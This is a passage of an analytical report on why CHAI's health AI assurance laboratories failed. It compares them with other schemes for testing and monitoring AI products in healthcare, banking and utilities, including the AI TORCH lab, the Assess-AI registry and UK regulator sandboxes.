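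CHAI turned instead to companies that sell hospitals software for overseeing their own AI tools. Anderson described the change as largely one of "naming conventions". That is hard to accept, because a hospital that monitors its tools with such software produces second-party evidence, whereas the laboratories were supposed to supply third-party evidence that other hospitals could use. The new programme was also unstable. In February 2026 one of the companies told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the programme and had asked the companies to stop describing themselves as certified.

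### Why the laboratories failed

Anderson's main explanation is that CHAI assumed doctors and nurses would most want tests before a purchase, but they cared more about monitoring afterwards.

The lack of developers waiting for tests at BeeKeeperAI supports part of this. Michael Blum, its chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many start-ups did not yet have a model ready to test, and that for those already selling one, another validation "could create waves". This suggests developers had little interest in testing, but it is weak evidence about demand from hospitals, because nobody had offered them a test report to buy. The 60-bed hospital might have wanted an outside report on its summariser, but it would have got one only if the vendor had paid for the test and agreed to publish the result.

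Thirty laboratories would also have needed 1,200 tests a year between them if each had to test 40 products a year to cover its costs. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised only about 1,450 AI-enabled devices in total. The market was larger than that figure suggests, because many health AI tools are not medical devices and some would need repeat tests. Still, the possible shortage of demand is a reason to start with two or three laboratories, as the JAMA proposal recommended.

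The second explanation is the cost of governance. Anderson recalls a conversation in early 2025 with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He did not name the hospital, so nobody can check the figure or what it covers. High costs would normally be a reason for hospitals to share the work, but a laboratory that tests models before purchase would not have saved this hospital much if most of the money went on monitoring models on its own wards. The story helps explain why CHAI moved to monitoring, but it does not show that tests before purchase were a bad idea.

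The unanswered questions about payment and conflicts of interest are better documented, since CHAI's own members raised them while the plan was still being pursued. The first provider did not answer them well. Developers would pay for the tests and could withhold the results, so a hospital could not have told a failed product from an untested one. Mount Sinai, which supplied some of the records, was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. It stood to gain if more developers paid to use the platform, though the investment gave it no direct stake in any particular model.

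Hospitals that host laboratories may also compete with the companies they test. Duke's health system was one of CHAI's founders. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026), Duke has built Scout, an AI tool that searches and summarises patients' records, and is licensing it to other health systems. If Duke had hosted a laboratory and the 60-bed hospital's vendor had submitted its summariser, Duke would have been testing a competitor's product.

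The dates do not fit well with federal hostility as the explanation for CHAI's decision to give up the laboratories. Republican lawmakers had criticised the FDA's involvement in June 2024, and Tazbaz and Tripathi left CHAI's board the following month. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republican members of Congress asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to withdraw its support for the laboratories. But the harshest attack came in October 2025, months after CHAI had given them up, so it cannot have caused that decision. It did damage the coalition, which Microsoft and Amazon then left.

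Less visibly, the change of government may have removed a potential reason for developers to submit their models. Days before President Biden left office, HHS wrote that it might consider new rules to encourage private validation of health AI, which could have given developers that reason, but there was little prospect of such rules after the election. Anderson does not give this as his reason. He says he has had good meetings with the new administration, though he also has an interest in staying on good terms with it.

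Weak demand and the unresolved questions about payment were probably the main causes, and they are closely connected. CHAI was asking developers to pay for a test that could embarrass them, when no regulator required it and few hospitals insisted on it. This is an inference from a single failure, and much of the evidence comes from one news outlet, which relied on Anderson's recollections and anonymous sources.

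### What the officials objected to

In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused the Biden administration of handing a regulator's work to a private group, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). They wrote that large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded CHAI and might use it to hold back smaller competitors. They refused to make taxpayers pay for laboratories that the government could not hold accountable.

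O'Neill also thought that no company should feel compelled to submit its work "for the analysis of their competitors" (Gizmodo, *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*). Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and not meant to replace regulation.

The objection about competitors is a good one, as Duke's position shows, but the claim that CHAI had the power to regulate start-ups is much weaker. O'Neill himself stressed that the coalition had no regulatory authority, and it never tested enough products to keep anyone out of the market. A voluntary test can become compulsory in practice if hospitals refuse to buy products without it, but any successful scheme would have that effect. A better remedy would be a host that sells no AI and accepts every product on the same terms.

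O'Neill later pointed out, in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, that AI companies can talk to federal agencies directly without paying dues to anyone. This addresses companies' access to government but doesn't help a hospital find out whether a product works.

### The Heart Association's laboratory

The American Heart Association announced a smaller version of the same idea in 2025. Its laboratory, run with Dandelion Health, tests algorithms that predict heart disease and related conditions such as diabetes. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* describes the process:

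1. The developer submits an algorithm and pays for the review.
2. Dandelion runs the algorithm on patient records without names.
3. Dandelion also estimates the financial effect of using it, from the cost of the condition and how often the algorithm is right.
4. A panel of experts from large and small health systems reviews the results and adds any clinical recommendations.

Dandelion can also select records that resemble the patients of a particular health system. A small hospital that cannot fully test a tool itself could use these records to get a rough idea of how the tool might perform on similar patients, but it would still need a small test of its own.

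The laboratory has produced at least one public report, on EchoGo Heart Failure, a tool from Ultromics that looks for a form of heart failure doctors often miss. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, July 2026) carried the company's announcement. The tool could have identified the condition 263 days earlier on average in patients who would otherwise have been diagnosed late. The analysis also projects that it would save 477 lives per 10,000 patients over five years and bring a health system up to $1.9 million in extra revenue.

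These results are modelled from past records, so the 477 people surviving are an estimate, not an observed effect of hospitals using the tool. The estimate depends on what doctors would have done with an earlier diagnosis and how well the treatment would have worked. Before buying, a hospital would want to know how many patients the tool flags wrongly, since each of them may need further tests. Ultromics's announcement gives neither the share of false alarms nor the tool's sensitivity, so a buyer would need to check the full report for both.

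The developer's role is also a reason for caution. Ultromics publicised the favourable findings, and the Heart Association's investment arm had previously invested in the company. The announcement discloses the investment and states that the laboratory works independently of the fund, but a reader still cannot tell whether the laboratory would have published a poor result.

The laboratory is now called AI TORCH, and the American Heart Association presents it largely as a service for developers. It has made more progress than CHAI's first provider, which had no models to test when it opened. But one public report is not enough to show that it helps hospitals make better purchases.

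### Radiology's shared registry

The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects results from AI tools that hospitals already use, such as programs that look for bleeding in the brain. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the hospital sends the registry the tool's result for each scan, along with the radiologist's written report, technical details of the scan and some facts about the patient, but not the patient's name. A large language model then extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, and the registry calculates how often the tool and the radiologist agree.

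The language model can misread a report, so the College calls the finding it extracts a "surrogate ground truth". If the model misreads 1% of reports, about ten in every 1,000 scans will have a wrong finding, and some of these will look like mistakes by the AI tool. A site can check the disputed cases.

Fees range from $1,500 for the smallest sites to $12,500 for the largest, plus a one-time $500 for sites new to the College's registries. The 60-bed hospital would probably pay close to the minimum. That is much less than the staff time for a separate monitoring programme would cost, though the hospital also has to install and connect the software.

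Thousands of imaging facilities take part in the College's older registries, for example on radiation doses. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that those facilities already have the software that sends data to Assess-AI, or an older version they can easily upgrade. The College also runs a recognition programme for hospitals that manage AI well, and contributing to Assess-AI is one of its criteria. This gives hospitals a reason to share data even when their own tools seem to be working.

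Agreement with radiologists is useful but easy to misread. If radiologists report bleeding in 50 of 1,000 scans, a tool that never raised an alarm would still agree with them on 95% of the scans. A hospital therefore has to look separately at the scans where the radiologist found something. Radiologists who see the tool's result before writing their reports may also repeat its mistakes, which the registry would count as agreement.

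A further weakness of comparisons with other sites is that a hospital can fall outside the national range by chance. The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a chart that shows a site's own agreement rate next to the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. Sites cannot see one another's figures. Suppose the national rate is 95%, based on 100,000 scans. If the interval comes from a simple calculation on those scans, it will run from about 94.9% to 95.1%. A hospital with 500 scans and the same underlying rate could easily score between 93% and 97%, and about nine in ten such hospitals would fall outside the national interval by chance alone. A hospital should therefore calculate an interval for its own rate before it complains to the vendor.

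Keeping each site's figures private probably encourages hospitals to join, but it also means a hospital choosing a product cannot look up how that product performed at five similar places. The College could allow this without naming anyone by publishing the spread of results for each product.

The registry covers at least 12 uses of AI, including the detection of blood clots in the lungs and fractures in the neck, according to the American College of Radiology's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the number of participating sites or an example of a fault that the registry caught. Coombs and colleagues, all three of whom work for the College or hold a post in it, describe a hypothetical case in which the registry could reveal a drop in agreement after a scanner upgrade. The registry is sensibly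 designed and in use, but there is little public evidence so far that it has changed a decision.

### Networks that help small hospitals

Some hospitals need help before they can use a test report or a registry. The Health AI Partnership, led from Duke, chose five organisations for a 12-month support programme that began in 2024. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes them as four community health centres and one hospital, which Diagnostics World News (2025) identifies as WakeMed. Two chose AI scribes, two chose products from their health records supplier and one chose a medical device. Experts from larger institutions then advised each organisation on how to evaluate and introduce its chosen tool.

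Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* follows one of the five, North Country Healthcare, which runs 13 rural clinics in northern Arizona. Its clinicians were already using free AI tools on their own, so the physician Jennifer Cortes wanted to set up something safer. North Country planned to pilot an AI scribe at one clinic. But the clinics had internet problems almost daily, and support for their health record software was about to end. The chief information officer and the compliance director both left during the programme. While working on rules for AI, staff also realised their rules for ordinary data were not in good order.

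None of these problems would have shown up in a laboratory's report on the scribe. Even a very good test is of limited use to a clinic whose connection fails every day. This is one organisation's experience, though Mark Sendak, who co-leads the partnership, has seen similar obstacles at other sites.

Scale is a greater difficulty. Sendak counts about 1,600 community health centres and more than 6,000 hospitals in the country, and estimates that at least 90% of them lack the expertise and infrastructure for AI. At five organisations a year, reaching the health centres alone would take 320 years. He and his colleagues want regional hubs funded by state or federal money, similar to the centres that helped clinics adopt telemedicine.

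The first cycle had ended by July 2026, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation says it was discussing next steps with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health. An independent evaluation should show whether the five organisations can now manage without their mentors. Until then, the programme is stronger evidence that small providers want help than that a year of advice is enough.

Foley & Lardner's *AI, Virtual Care, and EHR Optimization* describes a three-year, $12 million programme from the American Hospital Association and the West Health Institute. The programme offers hospitals practical support, a digital hub and contact with others that have introduced the same technology. Divided among 6,000 hospitals, the money would come to $2,000 each, so most of the benefit will have to come from shared materials. The programme helps hospitals adopt "proven technologies" but does not test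 products, so someone else has to establish which technologies are proven.

### Testing programmes run by regulators

A regulator avoids the problem of competing hosts because it does not sell AI. Two UK regulators run programmes. In 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, opened AI Airlock, where it works with companies on products that existing rules handle badly. The first group included software that drafts radiology reports and a service for monitoring AI tools in hospitals. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority started AI Live Testing for financial firms that are close to using an AI system. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first participants. Advai, a testing firm that also took part in Singapore's pilot, provides technical help.

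The regulators use both programmes to learn which evidence to ask for and where their rules are unclear. Neither programme certifies products. A company cannot present a place in AI Airlock as approval, and a bank that takes part in AI Live Testing remains responsible for its system. Other organisations can use the published lessons to design their own tests, but the lessons do not rank products, so a small hospital cannot use them to choose between two summarisers.

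These programmes also reach only a few organisations at a time, and those that apply are probably more confident in their systems than most. Participants may be reluctant to reveal serious faults to their regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority can reduce that reluctance by explaining beforehand how it will treat reported problems, but it cannot promise to ignore harm to customers.

*Misaligned by design* proposes going further in the Nordic countries, with regional testing centres hosted by medicines agencies, networks of primary-care researchers and the bodies that approve medical devices in Europe. The centres would check training data, try to provoke false statements and monitor systems over time. Doctors' practices would supply cases in the local language, which matters for a tool that summarises Finnish or Icelandic notes. The tasks are taken from the American laboratories, but the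 host organisations already have a public mandate. Because this is only a proposal, it is not known whether the agencies would have enough money and testers.

### What banks share

American banks have shared information about vendors for years. Many use a standard questionnaire from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation, so that a vendor can answer one set of questions about security and other controls instead of a different set from every customer. In 2018, large financial firms including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America founded TruSight, which assessed a vendor's controls once and made the report available to many clients. S&P Global, a data company, bought TruSight in 2023.

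These services cover much of the common part of an assessment. A small bank that buys a chatbot can use them to learn how the vendor protects customers' data and what happens if its servers fail, but not how often the chatbot misstates a fee. A questionnaire is also only first-party evidence, so a report in which an assessor has checked the answers is stronger.

Banks have a reason to pay for this information that hospitals mostly lack. Examiners expect banks to investigate important suppliers, and a shared report saves them that work. This may be why bank schemes found paying customers and CHAI's laboratories did not. But the two sectors differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

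Certification has been harder to establish. In July 2020 the FDIC asked for comments on a private body that would set standards for models and technology suppliers, with voluntary certification for those that met them. A bank could have relied on a certificate for part of its checks, but would still have had to test a credit model on its own borrowers. No working certification scheme followed, and in 2026 the FDIC was again considering a standards body for bank vendors.

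In February 2026 the US Treasury released a risk framework for AI in financial services, developed with the industry. It adapts NIST's general framework and lists the controls a firm should have, depending on how extensively it uses AI. A common list makes it easier for banks to compare their practices or for a vendor to prepare one set of documents. The framework contains no test results, so two banks that follow it could still buy the same faulty product.

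### What utilities share

Electricity companies have strong institutions for joint work. EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, started a consortium on AI for the power sector in 2025 and has tested language models on questions about the industry. The North American Transmission Forum, an association of transmission companies, helps maintain a common questionnaire on suppliers' cyber security. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has published guidance on machine learning in control rooms.

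None of these schemes is a shared assessment of an AI product. A utility can use EPRI's tests to compare how well models answer questions about electrical transformers, but the tests do not cover a vendor's application that draws on the utility's own manuals. The supplier questionnaire concerns security, and NERC's guidance leaves each company to test its own tools.

A shared product test should be easier for demand forecasts than for most medical tools, since nobody has to label cases. Ten utilities could replay the same two winters through a vendor's product and send EPRI their hourly errors. They would learn how much the tool's accuracy varies between regions, and whether it fails everywhere on the same cold evenings. They could share the errors without revealing the locations of lines or substations, which they would have to protect.

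### Design choices that seem to matter

Only CHAI's laboratories have clearly failed. None of the other schemes for AI has published enough results to prove that it works, so the comparison can only show which choices look promising.

Assurance schemes may grow more easily if they use data that organisations already collect. The College of Radiology could add AI to registries and software that hospitals already had, whereas CHAI needed new laboratories, agreements and customers at the same time. This inference rests on one case, and would be stronger if a registry for sepsis alerts or demand forecasts grew in the same way.

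Several cases suggest that assurance schemes should charge the people who rely on the results. Radiology sites and banks pay for information about products they use, so they have a reason to want it to be accurate. The Heart Association's laboratory shows that a scheme can find customers when developers pay, but developers prefer to publicise good news. The pollution audits in Gujarat also suggest that letting the assessed company choose and pay the assessor is risky. However, no study has varied only the payer in an AI scheme.

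CHAI first promised public report cards but later let developers decide whether to publish. A scheme could instead require every developer to agree before testing that customers will see the result, perhaps after 60 days to repair any faults. Some developers would refuse, which would be useful information for a buyer. This proposal is based mainly on CHAI's experience, and no scheme described here has tried it.

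The host of an assurance scheme should not compete with the companies it tests. The evidence for this comes mainly from the dispute over CHAI. A professional body or regulator is an obvious candidate, but the Heart Association's investment in Ultromics shows that a non-profit can have conflicts of interest too.

**A sector body should start with a narrow task, but check that someone wants it done.** The radiology registry covers specific findings on scans, and the Heart Association covers one field of medicine. BeeKeeperAI's service was narrower than either, starting with heart failure alone, yet it opened with no models to test. CHAI planned 30 laboratories before its members had agreed on who would pay for any of them. A sector body can check demand cheaply by asking ten deployers to commit money and three vendors to accept the terms before it builds anything.
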